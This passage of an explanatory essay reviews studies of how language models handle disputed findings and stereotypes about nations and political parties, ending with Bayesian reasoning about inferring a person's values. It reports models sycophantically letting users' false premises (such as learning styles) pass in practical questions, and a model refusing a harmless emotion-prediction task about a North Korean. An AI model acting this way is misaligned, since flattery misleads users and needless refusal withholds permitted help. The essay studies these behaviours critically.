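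Asking ChatGPT-4o for accuracy made its summaries more likely to draw broad conclusions. Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 had a broad conclusion, compared with 65 of the model's summaries when the prompt only asked for a summary and 80 when it also said to avoid inaccuracies. The added request may have led the model to write in a more authoritative style, but the experiment doesn't show why. Reducing the randomness of the output to its minimum cut the odds of a broad conclusion by 76%.

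Peters and Chin-Yee compared the models' summaries of medical articles with those in *NEJM Journal Watch*, where specialists summarise research for doctors. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times higher in the models' summaries than in the specialists', which did not differ reliably from the original articles in this respect.

Peters and Chin-Yee counted any broadening as an error, even where other evidence might justify it. They tested models from early 2025 and before. Later models may behave differently, although the newer models they tested were generally worse than the older ones. The experiment covers only summaries of a supplied text. A model could also lose qualifications when it answers from memory, which would matter more for the Osaka user. Once people publish these summaries, later models may train on them.

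### Can models tell which findings are unreliable?

A model might make up for this if it learned which findings to distrust. Retractions are the easiest case, because a journal has formally withdrawn the paper. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three open-weight models the titles and abstracts of 161 retracted articles that had received a lot of public attention. The models classified 82–88% of them as not retracted. They had learned something about retractions, since they almost never classified a sound article as retracted and tended to agree on which articles were. But many of the wrong answers cited only the lack of any sign of retraction in the title and abstract, as if the models had relied on the prompt rather than their training. An assistant with web search could look up whether an article had been retracted.

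Some of this comes from the training text. Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, estimated that one public collection of scientific papers for training models contains about 12,200 retracted papers. For 79% of them, nothing in the collection mentions the retraction. An AI model did nearly all the reading behind these estimates, and Gracia co-founded a company that develops the measuring tool, so the exact numbers deserve some caution.

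Gracia also tested whether models can recognise a correction. Five models were given two versions of a passage from EU law, one with an error and one with the official correction, and asked which version applies. They were right 53% of the time, about as often as by guessing. When each passage had a date and a label saying whether it was the original or the correction, the four larger models were right 99–100% of the time. So the models could follow a label but could rarely work out from the content which version had replaced the other. Academic disputes don't come with such labels. Hofstede's chapter on individualism, for example, isn't marked as superseded, and it shouldn't be, because the dispute is still open.

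Failed replications fall somewhere between retractions and open disputes. Saynova, Hansson and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models*, tested whether models could identify them without any direct question about replication. They used 14 experiments from Many Labs 2, nine of which had replicated with human participants. Four models answered each experiment's questions 1,000 times as simulated respondents. If the simulated answers showed the original effect, Saynova and colleagues counted this as a prediction that the finding would replicate. They scored the predictions with

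F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

where precision is the share of predicted successes that really replicated, and recall is the share of real successes that the model predicted.

Mistral 7B had an F1 score of 0.77. Its precision and recall imply that, of the 11 experiments with usable answers, it reproduced five of the seven that had replicated and one of the four that had not, for an F1 of 10/13. Predicting that all 11 would replicate would give a slightly higher F1 of 14/18, or 0.78. Mistral classified eight experiments correctly, compared with seven for that simple rule, but a margin of one experiment means little.

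Larger tests suggest that models reproduce effects too easily. Hoq and Weninger (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments*, cite work by Cui and colleagues in which GPT-4 reproduced 73–81% of the main effects published in dozens of psychology experiments. The simulated effects were often larger than the human ones, and GPT-4 sometimes produced significant effects where the original researchers had found none. These results suggest that simulated answers are a poor guide to which theories of human behaviour are sound, though they don't show whether a model would identify a failed finding if asked about it.

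### Models reject popular myths better than people do

However, there is good evidence that language models reject most common psychological myths. Koopman and Zuccon (2025), in *Humans are more gullible than LLMs in believing common psychological myths*, asked four models whether 50 statements from a well-known book of such myths were true. The myths included the claims that we use only 10% of our brains and that handwriting reveals personality. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 accepted 8% of the myths, Llama 3.3 accepted 22% and GPT-4o accepted 24%. People in the human samples used for comparison accepted 51–63%.

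This counts against the claim that models simply repeat whatever is popular. Koopman and Zuccon suggest that models may have seen more text refuting these myths than supporting them. This seems plausible because the myths are famous partly for being wrong, and articles debunking them are common online. It would also fit the evidence on frequency. There is no comparable popular literature criticizing Hofstede.

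All 50 statements in the test are supposed to be false, so a model that answered "false" to everything would get a perfect score. At least one of the statements, that psychiatric labels stigmatise people and cause harm, seems more like a contested claim than a myth.

The models were easy to influence. They generally accepted the most myths when the prompt began "I truly believe" and the fewest when it began "I'm very sceptical of". Koopman and Zuccon then tried retrieval, adding the top result from a search of general web pages to the prompt. This reduced Llama 4's rate of accepting myths from 8% to zero, but Gemini's rose from 8% to 10%. With a retrieved passage in the prompt, the user's stated opinion made much less difference.

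Koopman and Zuccon also had each model write a passage arguing for or against a myth, then gave it that passage as though it were a retrieved document. When given a case against the myths, three of the models accepted none of them and GPT-4o accepted 8%. When given a case in favour, Llama 3.3 accepted 65%, Gemini 51% and GPT-4o 41%, while Llama 4 stayed at 4%. So most of these models had learned both sides well enough to argue either, and the side they took depended heavily on the prompt.

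### The same myth in a practical question

People seeking advice rarely ask whether a theory is true. *Large language models outperform humans in identifying neuromyths but show sycophantic behavior* (Richter, Spitzer and colleagues, 2025) tested how models respond when users take neuromyths for granted. Neuromyths are popular misconceptions about the brain and learning. One of the best known is that pupils learn better when teaching matches their "learning style", such as visual or auditory.

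Richter and colleagues tested ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Gemini on 20 neuromyths, presenting each in four ways. The first version asked directly whether the statement was correct, and the second was a practical question that assumed the myth, such as a teacher asking for resource ideas for "my visual learners". The third version added a request to base the answer on scientific evidence, and the fourth added "Please explicitly correct unsupported assumptions." Between them, two raters put each version to each model 14 times. For the practical questions, they counted a reply as an error if it contained no hint that the assumption was wrong.

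| Version | ChatGPT | DeepSeek | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 27% | 26% | 26% |
| Teacher's practical question | 65% | 66% | 51% |
| Practical question, asking for scientific evidence | 56% | 64% | 36% |
| Practical question, asking to correct unsupported assumptions | 24% | 21% | 14% |

When asked directly about such myths, the models made fewer errors than teachers, who typically accept 40–60% of them. The models also got only 6–17% of a set of true statements wrong, so they weren't just rejecting everything. But error rates roughly doubled or more when the same myth was part of a practical question. Adding one sentence brought error rates back down to slightly below the rate for direct questions, so the models could evidently identify many of the myths they had let pass.

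The general request for scientific evidence helped far less, especially with DeepSeek. This result and the failure of the accuracy prompt in Peters and Chin-Yee's experiment suggest that naming the specific error works better than asking a model to be careful.

Richter and colleagues attribute the gap to sycophancy, a tendency to go along with what the user seems to believe. The model may also just be answering the question. A teacher who asks for visual materials can get good ones without a correction about learning styles, and pictures may well help the whole class. Leaving a myth uncorrected is worse when the advice depends on it. Another question asked how to sort students into tracks by their "genetic mental capacity", on the assumption that nothing can change it. The error rate counts both omissions equally, so it probably overstates the harm. All three models were versions from 2024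 or early 2025.

Neither Richter and colleagues nor Koopman and Zuccon tested Hofstede's dimensions, the WEIRD contrast or moral foundations theory. Their results make a similar gap plausible for these theories but don't establish one. Like the teacher, a manager might ask how to give feedback to a Japanese team "since they're collectivist". An assistant might offer sensible tips without mentioning that researchers dispute the premise, even if it could explain the dispute on request.

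The gap could be larger for contested theories than for neuromyths. Many articles state flatly that learning styles are a myth, whereas the evidence against the view that Japan is collectivist is spread over technical papers, and some researchers still defend that view. The gap would also be harder to measure. A model can simply say that a neuromyth is false, but it should tell the manager that the evidence is mixed and that the people on the team may differ. Raters would have to decide how much of that a short reply needs.

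The Osaka user's case is harder than the manager's. The manager states the theory, so an assistant told to correct unsupported assumptions can respond to that statement. In the Osaka case, the assistant makes the assumption itself, and telling it to check the user's assumptions may not lead it to check its own.

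## What models assume about nations and political groups

Researchers can find an assistant's assumptions by changing only the country or party in a prompt and comparing the answers. Deciding whether the answers are wrong is harder because this requires a reliable measure of what people in that country or party think.

### Ten dilemmas from ten countries

The advice experiment by Jeripity Venkata used three models available in early 2026: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In each dilemma, other people are putting pressure on the user. One woman's husband expects her to give up her career, and another user feels nothing for the person their family wants them to marry.

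Three models each answered ten dilemmas in 28 versions, giving 840 replies. Nine countries had three versions each, one in the local language without a country label, one in the local language with a label (such as "I am from Japan"), and one in English with a label. The American version was in English without a label. The averages below come from the published scores, where 1 is collectivist and 5 is individualist.

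| Country | Survey benchmark | Advice in English, country named | Advice, all versions | Gap between advice and benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 2.05 | 3.78 | 3.91 | +1.86 |
| India | 2.22 | 3.05 | 3.04 | +0.82 |
| China | 2.50 | 3.50 | 3.65 | +1.16 |
| Russia | 2.76 | 3.85 | 3.96 | +1.19 |
| Brazil | 3.24 | 4.02 | 4.13 | +0.89 |
| South Korea | 3.34 | 3.77 | 3.87 | +0.54 |
| Germany | 3.51 | 4.40 | 4.22 | +0.70 |
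| Mexico | 3.52 | 3.50 | 3.69 | +0.17 |
| United States | 3.58 | not tested | 4.23 | +0.65 |
| Japan | 4.11 | 3.50 | 3.68 | −0.43 |

The advice varied much less between countries than the benchmarks did. Every country's average except India's lies between 3.65 and 4.23, so a country's gap depends mostly on its benchmark. Japanese users got about the same advice as Chinese and Mexican users, but Japan has the only negative gap because its benchmark is so high.

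The country label still changed the models' advice. In English, advice on the dilemmas averaged 4.23 without a label and 4.40 with "I am from Germany." Naming any of the other eight countries lowered the average, by 1.18 points for India and 0.73 for Japan. Greater caution with foreigners can't fully explain these differences, because the German label raised the average. The models treated Japan much like China and Mexico and very differently from Germany, although Japan's survey answers were the most individualist of the ten countries.

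Gemini had the smallest average gap of the three models, at +0.46 against +0.89 for Claude and +0.92 for GPT-5.4, but the largest gap for Japan, at −0.79 against −0.33 for Claude and −0.18 for GPT-5.4. Both results are consistent with Gemini's advice being roughly half a point more collectivist than the other models' for every country. That would bring it closer to most of the benchmarks and further from Japan's, even if its picture of each country were no more accurate.

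Language had no consistent effect. When prompts in both languages named the country, switching from English to the local language made Claude's advice 0.14 points more collectivist and Gemini's 0.14 points more individualist, while GPT-5.4's did not clearly change. The topic mattered more. The advice was furthest above the benchmark on whether a woman should keep her career after marriage (+1.85) and on arranged marriage (about +1.8). When a user wanted to challenge their manager, the models' advice was slightly more deferential than the benchmark (−0.26).

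### How much the gaps can tell us

Each benchmark is a country's average answer to one World Values Survey question, and five questions cover all ten dilemmas. Some of the matches are loose. Jeripity Venkata labels the benchmark for arranged marriage as attitudes to divorce, and the one for a user whose family opposes therapy as religion. When GPT-4o matched the dilemmas to questions independently, it chose the same question for seven of the ten.

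In the therapy dilemma, the user has had severe anxiety for almost a year, a doctor has recommended a therapist, and the user says "I feel I genuinely need help". An assistant that recommends therapy for medical reasons will probably score as individualist. Nigeria's benchmark is 1.09, because religion is important to Nigerians, so the same reply counts as a large bias when the user is Nigerian. Similarly, the married woman says she doesn't want to give up her career, so advice to keep it may be based on her own words and not on an assumption about her country.

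There also seems to be a problem with the scale. Jeripity Venkata converted the survey averages to the judges' range with

benchmark = 1 + 4 × (x − min) / (max − min)

where x is the national average and, according to the paper, min and max are the ends of the survey question's answer scale. Japan's benchmark is 5.00 for both divorce and religion, and China's is 1.00 for authority. A national average can reach the end of an answer scale only if every respondent gives the same extreme answer, which is hardly possible. More likely, min and max were the lowest and highest countries. In that case 5.00 means only that Japan came first among the countries compared, whereas a judge's 5 means strongly individualist advice. Subtracting one from the other doesn't give a meaningful amount, so we shouldn't read much into the size of the +0.76 average or of Japan's −0.43.

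Jeripity Venkata checked the Japanese result by leaving out the three dilemmas about marriage and women's careers, and the gap grew slightly, to −0.48. But this check kept both dilemmas that use the religion benchmark, where the advice could only match Japan's 5.00 or fall below it.

The measure is also the disputed single scale from collectivist to individualist. China scores 1.00 on authority, at the collectivist end, and 4.99 on religion, almost at the individualist end, so its average of 2.50 doesn't describe its answer on either topic. Mexico scores 5.00 on authority but 1.86 on divorce.

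The judges were two other models, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3. Their scores correlated at 0.575, so they shared only about a third of their variance. The judges' instructions named the user's country. A judge that associates Japan with duty to the group might score the same advice lower for a Japanese user, which could account for part of the 0.73-point drop. Hiding the country from the judges and removing mentions of it from the replies would show how large that part is.

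Given these problems, the comparison between labels is more reliable than the comparison with survey answers. The models, or perhaps the judges, treated a Japanese user as more group-minded than a German or an American. Researchers still dispute the human evidence that would show whether this is a mistake.

### Advice for 36 countries

In *How Well Do LLMs Represent Values Across Cultures?*, Kharchenko, Roosta and colleagues (2024) used Hofstede's scores as the benchmark. They prepared 50 dilemmas for each of five dimensions and made five models pick a side. In one dilemma about individualism, a medicine would help protect the user's family from infection but make every day painful for the user. The models either answered as someone "proudly and thoroughly" from one of 36 countries or received the dilemma in that country's language with no country named. For each dimension, the table shows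 how strongly the share of choices at the high end correlated with the countries' scores.

| Dimension | Country named, range over five models | Language only, range over five models |
|---|---|---|
| Individualism | 0.18 to 0.46 | −0.13 to 0.48 |
| Uncertainty avoidance | 0.03 to 0.39 | −0.35 to 0.04 |
| Masculinity | 0.02 to 0.26 | −0.28 to 0.00 |
| Long-term orientation | −0.11 to 0.08 | −0.13 to 0.03 |
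| Power distance | −0.49 to 0.14 | −0.40 to 0.02 |

Individualism is the only dimension on which every model's advice clearly followed the scores when the prompt named the country. On power distance, four of the five models gave less hierarchical advice when they answered for more hierarchical countries. The paper's text describes only one result as statistically significant, a correlation of 0.71 for GPT-4o on individualism in widely used languages. Its table marks most of the correlations as significant, but nearly all of them are weak.

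Kharchenko and colleagues conclude that models can tell the two ends of a dimension apart but don't apply the difference consistently. Their evidence for the first claim is that the models could sort countries into high and low scorers with 58–86% accuracy, the highest they obtained. This is modest evidence that the models have learned the theory, because if most countries are on the same side of a dimension, a model could also do fairly well by always naming that side.

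The models mostly gave collectivist answers for Japan and individualist ones for the United States. Kharchenko and colleagues treat this as a possible error because the two countries have similar individualism scores. But they took those scores from the Hofstede Insights website, which had replaced the original IBM scores with a revised set. By the original scores, the models ranked the two countries correctly. The models may have learned those scores, or just the popular belief that Japan is more collectivist, which the original scores happen to fit.

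A model's answers can also lean towards one country's values when the prompt mentions no country. *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (Negru, Lemnaru and colleagues, 2026) tested whether two American and two Chinese models agreed with statements from an online debating site. The two groups differed in the same direction as Hofstede's scores for the United States and China on all six dimensions. However, the comparison used only the statements on which the groups gave different answers, so it exaggerates how far apart they are. Luther and Brown had found DeepSeek's models closer to the American scores. A model's own opinions on topics such as unpaid internships also don't show what it would assume about a Chinese user.

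### Playing a nationality

Models may use the language of a theory to explain their answers. A small Llama model, for example, mentioned Confucian unity to explain why it assigned shame to a Chinese person. It was one of four models that Kamruzzaman and colleagues tested with 7,665 emotional events and 110 nationalities. The models assigned shame more often to people from Asia and the Pacific, and fear and joy more often to Africans.

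Kamruzzaman and colleagues asked for explanations of 2,000 answers and read some of the explanations. Those for countries such as China, India, Cuba and Malawi mentioned social harmony and family expectations, while those for the United States and Britain mentioned personal freedom and well-being. The researchers see Hofstede's contrast between collectivism and individualism in "many responses" but don't give a count.

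Such reasons may explain little. For an Indian arguing with a spouse about a new house, Llama's answer was frustration. Its explanation was that family expectations would make heated discussions common in India, but also that keeping the peace is paramount there. Because this uses family-mindedness to account for both arguing and hating to argue, it would have fitted almost any emotion.

The events came from a dataset published in 1994, which also recorded what people had felt. In a second task, the models had to choose among the same seven emotions. They recognised joy in at least 85% of cases for each of the 16 countries, but shame in only 20% for Americans and Australians, 34% for Chinese people and 65% for Malawians. The low figure for Chinese people doesn't fit a simple stereotype of them as easily shamed. However, the countries contributed different events, which may explain some of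 these differences.

### Do people fit the textbook?

These experiments compare models with scores or survey answers. In *The Curious Case of Curiosity across Human Cultures and LLMs*, Borah, Jin and Mihalcea (2025) instead used questions that people in 18 countries had posted on Yahoo! Answers, without a researcher present. They told six models to write questions as people from those countries, then used word counts to score both sets on seven textbook expectations. For example, Western questions should be more individualist, and Asian and Latin American ones more collectivist.

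The people's questions clearly fitted two of the seven expectations, that Westerners are more indulgent and more open to change. The result for individualism was mixed. Questions from Thailand were collectivist, as expected, but those from Mexico and Taiwan were the most individualist.

The smallest model, Llama-3-8B, matched three of the seven expectations. It was the only model to match the one about individualism, though Borah and colleagues call that match partial in their appendix. GPT-5 and Qwen3-14B clearly matched none, and their results were mostly mixed. Claude Sonnet 4 went against five, including the one about individualism. Borah and colleagues conclude that models "still default to stereotypes", but on the textbook expectations, at least, that describes Llama-3-8B better than the other models.

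The human data in the comparison are not very reliable. They included only 54 questions from Mexico and 52 from Thailand, spread over 16 topics. Borah and colleagues also translated the non-English questions with Google Translate, which can add an "I" where the original language leaves it out. People who post on an anonymous website may also be unusual. The study gives reason to doubt that textbook differences appear in everything people write, but it is weak evidence about any particular country.

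Borah and colleagues also asked the models which topics interest people in each country most. GPT-5 ranked family and relationships first for India, Mexico, Thailand and the Philippines, and politics first for the United States, Britain and Germany. This looks like the contrast between collectivist and individualist countries, except that GPT-5 also ranked family first for Canada and Italy.

Most of the models' rankings were negatively correlated with how often people had asked about each topic. This is doubtful evidence that the models' assumptions were poor, because many topics in the human ranking may have been tied. The top four topics listed for people in both India and Australia are arts, beauty, business and cars, the first four in alphabetical order.

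### Exaggerating the parties

Models also make assumptions about political groups, and there the usual error is to make the groups more different than they are. Jeoung, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models Through Representative Heuristics*, measured this with a formula that economists had used to study human stereotypes:

E_model(A) = (1 + γ) · E(A) − γ · E(B)

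Here E(A) and E(B) are the average positions that members of two groups report for themselves, and E_model(A) is the position the model gives for group A. The formula can also be written as

E_model(A) = E(A) + γ · (E(A) − E(B))

so the model starts from group A's real position and moves it away from group B by γ times the real difference. If γ is zero, the model is accurate. A positive γ means that it exaggerates, and a negative one that it puts group A too close to group B, or even on the far side of it.

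In a long-running American election survey, Republicans placed themselves at 5.11 on average and Democrats at 3.46, on a scale from 1 (extremely liberal) to 7 (extremely conservative). GPT-4 put Republicans at 6.00, which is 0.89 too high. The two groups' averages differ by 1.65, so γ is 0.89 / 1.65, or 0.54. Survey respondents placed the Republican Party at 5.19 on average, which gives a γ of only 0.05.

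Across ten political questions, six models released between 2023 and 2024 had an average γ of 0.59 to 1.66, compared with 0.44 for people. These averages probably overstate how much the models exaggerate. On women's rights, for example, the parties' members differed by only 0.27 points, so an error of one point produces a γ of 3.7. The survey file also covers 1948 to 2020, so a model that describes today's parties correctly could appear to exaggerate if the parties were closer together for much of that time.

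Jeoung and colleagues also had the models fill in the Moral Foundations Questionnaire for each party and compared the results with answers from 266 Republicans and 450 Democrats. They reversed the scales for care and fairness so that a higher score was always more Republican. The γ values in the table below are for Republicans.

| Foundation | GPT-4 | Gemini Pro | GPT-3.5 | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
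| Care | −0.44 | −0.04 | 0.06 | −0.55 |
| Fairness | −0.49 | 1.13 | 1.13 | 0.18 |
| Loyalty | 2.14 | 1.05 | 0.22 | 0.86 |
| Authority | 1.25 | 0.49 | 0.09 | −0.13 |
| Sanctity | 0.48 | −0.40 | −0.16 | −0.27 |
| Average | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.27 | 0.02 |

All four models exaggerated how much more Republicans value loyalty than Democrats do, and none made Republicans seem noticeably less caring than they are. Two other models had very different averages, 0.90 for Qwen2.5 72B and −0.33 for Llama 3 8B. For Democrats, the models' answers were mostly too low, which exaggerates their difference from Republicans.

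GPT-4's γ for loyalty needs careful interpretation because it is calculated from Republicans alone, and GPT-4 also overestimated the loyalty of Democrats. The published numbers imply that Republicans averaged about 3.9 on a six-point scale and Democrats about 3.4, while GPT-4 gave Republicans 4.9. Part of its error was overestimating how much Americans in general care about loyalty.

An assistant that made GPT-4's error might tell a Republican user that an argument for school reform should appeal to loyalty, even though the average Republican in this sample was only half a point above the average Democrat. Two members of the same party can easily differ by more than that.

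### Prompts that reduced the exaggeration

Jeoung and colleagues tried three changes to the prompt. The first added an explanation that people tend to overestimate traits that distinguish a group. The second asked the model to give reasons. The third gave the model its first answer together with the explanation and let it revise that answer.

A different measure of the effect, κ, is the ratio of how often a model gives the most stereotypical answer for one party to how often it gives it for the other, divided by the share of the first party's members who choose that answer. If a model gives an answer ten times as often for Republicans as for Democrats, and 25% of Republicans choose it, κ is 10 / 0.25, or 40. The table shows κ for the Moral Foundations Questionnaire. κ was 23 when calculated from the human answers alone.

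| Model | Original prompt | With explanation | Asked for reasons | Asked to revise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 192 | 57 | 67 | 40 |
| GPT-4 | 157 | 48 | 49 | 18 |
| GPT-3.5 | 72 | 29 | 37 | 53 |
| Gemini Pro | 59 | 43 | 51 | 31 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 20 | 21 | 21 | 10 |
| Llama 3 8B | 19 | 14 | 21 | 21 |

Asking for a revision worked best for four of the six models. Every change helped the four models that started well above the human figure, but the other two had little to correct and sometimes got slightly worse. On the political questions, asking for reasons worked best overall. The explanation also helped, which fits the experiments on neuromyths, where naming the specific error was effective.

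It is less clear whether the models' pictures of the parties became more accurate. Qwen had the highest average γ on this questionnaire but one of the lowest values of κ, so the two measures can rank models very differently. κ also falls when a model gives more varied answers, because each answer is then less strongly tied to one party. Jeoung and colleagues' main table reports only κ for the changed prompts, so the drop in GPT-4's κ from 157 to 18 may not mean that its picture of the average Republican became more accurate.

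They also compared Llama 2 before and after post-training and suggest that post-training may increase the exaggeration, since the earlier version placed Republicans at less extreme positions on several questions. On government help for Black Americans, however, the earlier version erred in the opposite direction, placing Republicans at 1, the position most in favour, when Republicans had placed themselves at 5.09.

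### A theory or just an assumption about a group?

Models clearly change their answers when a prompt names a country or a political party. This is good evidence that they hold assumptions about groups, but much weaker evidence that those assumptions come from academic theories.

The best evidence that models draw on a theory is the wording of the explanations that Kamruzzaman and colleagues collected, which mention Confucian harmony and family duty. However, those explanations came from small models told to play a nationality. The advice for 36 countries is evidence against the use of a theory. A model that reasoned from Hofstede's theory should follow his scores on power distance and long-term orientation as well as on individualism, and these models didn't. Their advice fits better with the stereotype that Asians are group-minded and Americans are not. Alternatively, the models may have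 learned only the most famous part of the theory, or the dilemmas may have measured the other dimensions badly.

GPT-4 exaggerated most on loyalty and authority, but this is weak evidence that moral foundations theory explains the exaggeration, because the questionnaire itself supplied the theory's categories. Five of the six models also had a higher average γ on the political questions, such as those on defence spending and health insurance, than on the moral ones. A general tendency to exaggerate group differences would produce both results.

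Some assumptions have no obvious connection to any of these theories. In the emotion experiment, the models attributed anger more often to men and sadness more often to women. Llama 3.2 sometimes refused to predict a North Korean's emotions, even when the event was a father coming home after a long illness. The refusals presumably come from news reports in its training data or from safety training, not from a theory of culture.

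## How a borrowed theory distorts the inference of one person's values

A wrong assumption about a country does a user little harm if the assistant drops it once the user says something that contradicts it. How fast it should do so depends on how sure it was at the start. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on evidence, makes this precise. For value inference it reads

P(values | evidence, group) ∝ P(evidence | values) · P(values | group)

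The left side is the probability that someone holds certain values, given their group and what they have said and done. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The middle term, the likelihood, is how probable the person's words and actions would be if they held those values. The last term, the prior, is how common those values are in the group.

A borrowed theory can supply the prior in an inference about someone's values, as when an assistant assumes that people in Osaka put the group first. It can also supply the likelihood, which is a model of how values lead to behaviour. Suppose an assistant has learned that Japanese people state their wishes indirectly. It could use that theory to justify discounting "I'd like to leave" as a vague hint, or treating it as very strong evidence because someone who usually hints has said it outright.

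Language models may not compute anything like Bayes' rule. According to *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026), pretrained models often fail to infer a user's hidden preferences, and a model trained to make the choices the rule recommends may not follow its steps internally. The rule is still a useful standard for how much a remark should change an estimate.

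### One remark against a theory

The numbers in this example are invented. On a five-point scale, 1 means always putting the family's wishes first and 5 means always putting one's own first. According to a theory, the Osaka user's group has an average of 2.0 and a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of 0.5. The group's true average is 3.5 and its true standard deviation is 1.0. The user mentions having wanted to design bridges since school. Taken alone, this remark suggests a score of 4, with a typical error of 1.0 because people exaggerate and their moods vary.

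If everything follows a bell curve, the best estimate is a weighted average of the prior's mean m and the remark r:

estimate = (m/s² + r/e²) / (1/s² + 1/e²)

where s is the spread of the prior and e is the error of the remark. The true figures give (3.5 + 4) / 2 = 3.75. With the theory's figures, the prior has four times the weight of the remark, so the estimate is (4 × 2.0 + 4) / 5 = 2.4. An assistant relying on the theory would still conclude that this user mostly puts the family first.

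The estimate would also be too precise. Its uncertainty is 0.45 under the theory, compared with 0.71 under the true prior. The theory's 95% range, about 1.5 to 3.3, excludes the right answer.

More remarks pointing to 4 would gradually correct the estimate. The table shows how many are needed and treats the theory's two mistakes separately.

| Prior | Estimate after one remark | Remarks needed to reach 3.75 |
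|---|---|---|
| Theory's average (2.0) and spread (0.5) | 2.4 | 28 |
| Theory's average, true spread (1.0) | 3.0 | 7 |
| True average (3.5), theory's spread | 3.6 | 4 |
| True average and spread | 3.75 | 1 |

Correcting only the spread reduces the number from 28 to 7. A theory that is wrong about a group's average therefore does much more damage if it also makes the group look uniform. A table of Hofstede's country scores gives one number per country and no spread, so a model that learned from such tables would have seen little evidence in them that people within a country differ.

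Few conversations contain 28 remarks about one value. The calculation also assumes that the remarks are independent, but someone who makes the same point in five ways gives less evidence than five independent remarks would.

If the assistant also discounts what the user says, the two mistakes multiply. Suppose it believes that Japanese people rarely say what they mean, and so doubles the typical error it assumes for a remark to 2.0. Its estimate after one remark falls to 2.1, and it needs 112 remarks to reach 3.75.

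### What knowing the country is worth

Earlier estimates attribute up to about a fifth of the variation in cultural values to differences between countries. If the true figure is a fifth, knowing a person's country leaves 80% of the variance unexplained. The typical error of a guess about that person's values is the square root of the unexplained variance, so knowing the country reduces it by only about 11% (√0.8 ≈ 0.89).

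This also shows how extremely narrow the theory's spread in the example was. If a fifth of the worldwide variance lies between countries, a true variance of 1.0 within the group implies a worldwide variance of 1.25. The theory's spread of 0.5, when squared, gives a variance of only 0.25 within the group. If every country were that uniform and the worldwide variance stayed the same, 80% of the variation would lie between countries, rather than the real 20%.

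Wang (2026), in *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, tested how a country label affects models' answers. The study used data on 685 respondents from each of 30 countries in the European Social Survey. Answering as each respondent, two models responded to 42 of the survey's questions about topics such as trust in the police, immigration and happiness. The full description of a respondent had 20 facts, including education, income and left–right political position.

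For each question, Wang compared the 30 simulated country averages with the real ones. When the description gave only gender, age and birth year, the median correlation was −0.03. Adding the country's name raised it to 0.52. The country's name alone also gave 0.52, while the full description gave 0.44. The models had evidently learned something about how countries differ, but further facts about the respondents didn't improve the correlation.

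The simulated answers were almost useless for telling apart people from the same country. Within a country, the median correlation between simulated and real answers was at most 0.028, which explains less than a thousandth of the variation. An ordinary regression on five demographic facts reached 0.21, although it had the advantage of being fitted to the survey's answers. For one model, 95% of the variation among simulated people from the same country was random variation between runs. Wang concludes that the label works as an assumption about the country that details about the respondent do not change.

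Even for country averages, Wang got more accurate predictions without a language model, by averaging the survey results of each country's neighbours. This method ranked countries about as well as the models did, with a median correlation of 0.55. Its average error in predicting the actual answers was 5.6% of the answer scale, compared with 18% for the better model, and it came closer on 41 of the 42 questions.

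Some of the models' errors came from how the questions were presented. Most answer scales had only numbers, and on 13 questions a higher number meant less of what the question measured. The better model ranked countries backwards on ten of these. When Wang labeled the ends of the scales in words, most of the reversals disappeared. On the 22 questions used for this test, the correlation within countries also rose, from 0.010 to 0.079, still well below the regression's.

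Both models were small, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and all the prompts were in English, so the results may not apply to a current assistant. *BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested larger models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on related tasks, one of which was to predict a person's answer to a question from a personality test. The best accuracy was 32.4% with only demographic facts and 49.0% with the person's answers to the other questions. Such tests normally offer five answers, so guessing would give 20%. The questions were about personality rather than values, but the person's other answers were clearly more useful for prediction than demographic facts.

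Models can do much better when they have a lot of personal evidence. Wang cites a study by Park and colleagues that gave models people's interviews or survey answers. The models reproduced those people's answers 82–86% as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers two weeks later. This is evidence that models can revise an assumption based on a person's group. But someone asking for advice usually provides only a few sentences.

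Both studies also found that simulated answers vary too little. Their spread was about 0.6 of the human spread in Wang's experiment, and 0.53 to 0.70 among the leading general-purpose models that Huang and colleagues compared. If an assistant's prior were too narrow by the same factor of 0.6, the user would need about 2.8 times as many remarks to correct it. But a small spread in the answers doesn't prove that the prior is narrow, because a careful forecaster who knows only people's age and gender should also make nearly the same guess for all of them.

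### Telling wants from mistakes

A model with a perfect prior can still misread what someone does. Suppose the Osaka user has worked at the family firm for ten years. They may want to be there, or they may want to leave but keep putting it off.

Suppose the user is equally likely, at first, to prefer staying or leaving. An assistant that expects people to act on their wishes might assume that 90% of those who prefer to stay would still be there, but only 10% of those who prefer to leave. It would then be 90% sure that the user prefers to stay. But if 60% of those who prefer to leave never get round to it, the right figure is 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6), or 60%. The difference comes entirely from the assumption about how often people fail to act on their wishes.

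Observing more of a person's behaviour can't settle which assumption is right. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* by splitting the explanation of behaviour into two parts. A reward function represents what the person wants, and a planner turns those wants into actions, including the person's usual mistakes. Any reward function will fit the behaviour if it is paired with the right planner.

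Three absurd pairings of what a person wants with how they act on it fit everything anyone does. In the first, the person wants nothing and acts purely out of habit. In the second, they want exactly what they do at each moment and never make a mistake. In the third, they want the opposite of everything they do and always make the worst possible choice for getting it. Watching the person for longer would not rule any of these out, because the proof already assumes complete knowledge of how they would act in every situation.

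Preferring the simplest explanation, the usual remedy, can favour the absurd pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. The absurd pairs are very simple by this measure because each needs little more than a description of the behaviour itself. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that sensible explanations are longer because they have to describe the details of human bias, but they present this as a conjecture. A sensible explanation also has a mirror image of nearly the same length, with both the wants and the planner reversed.

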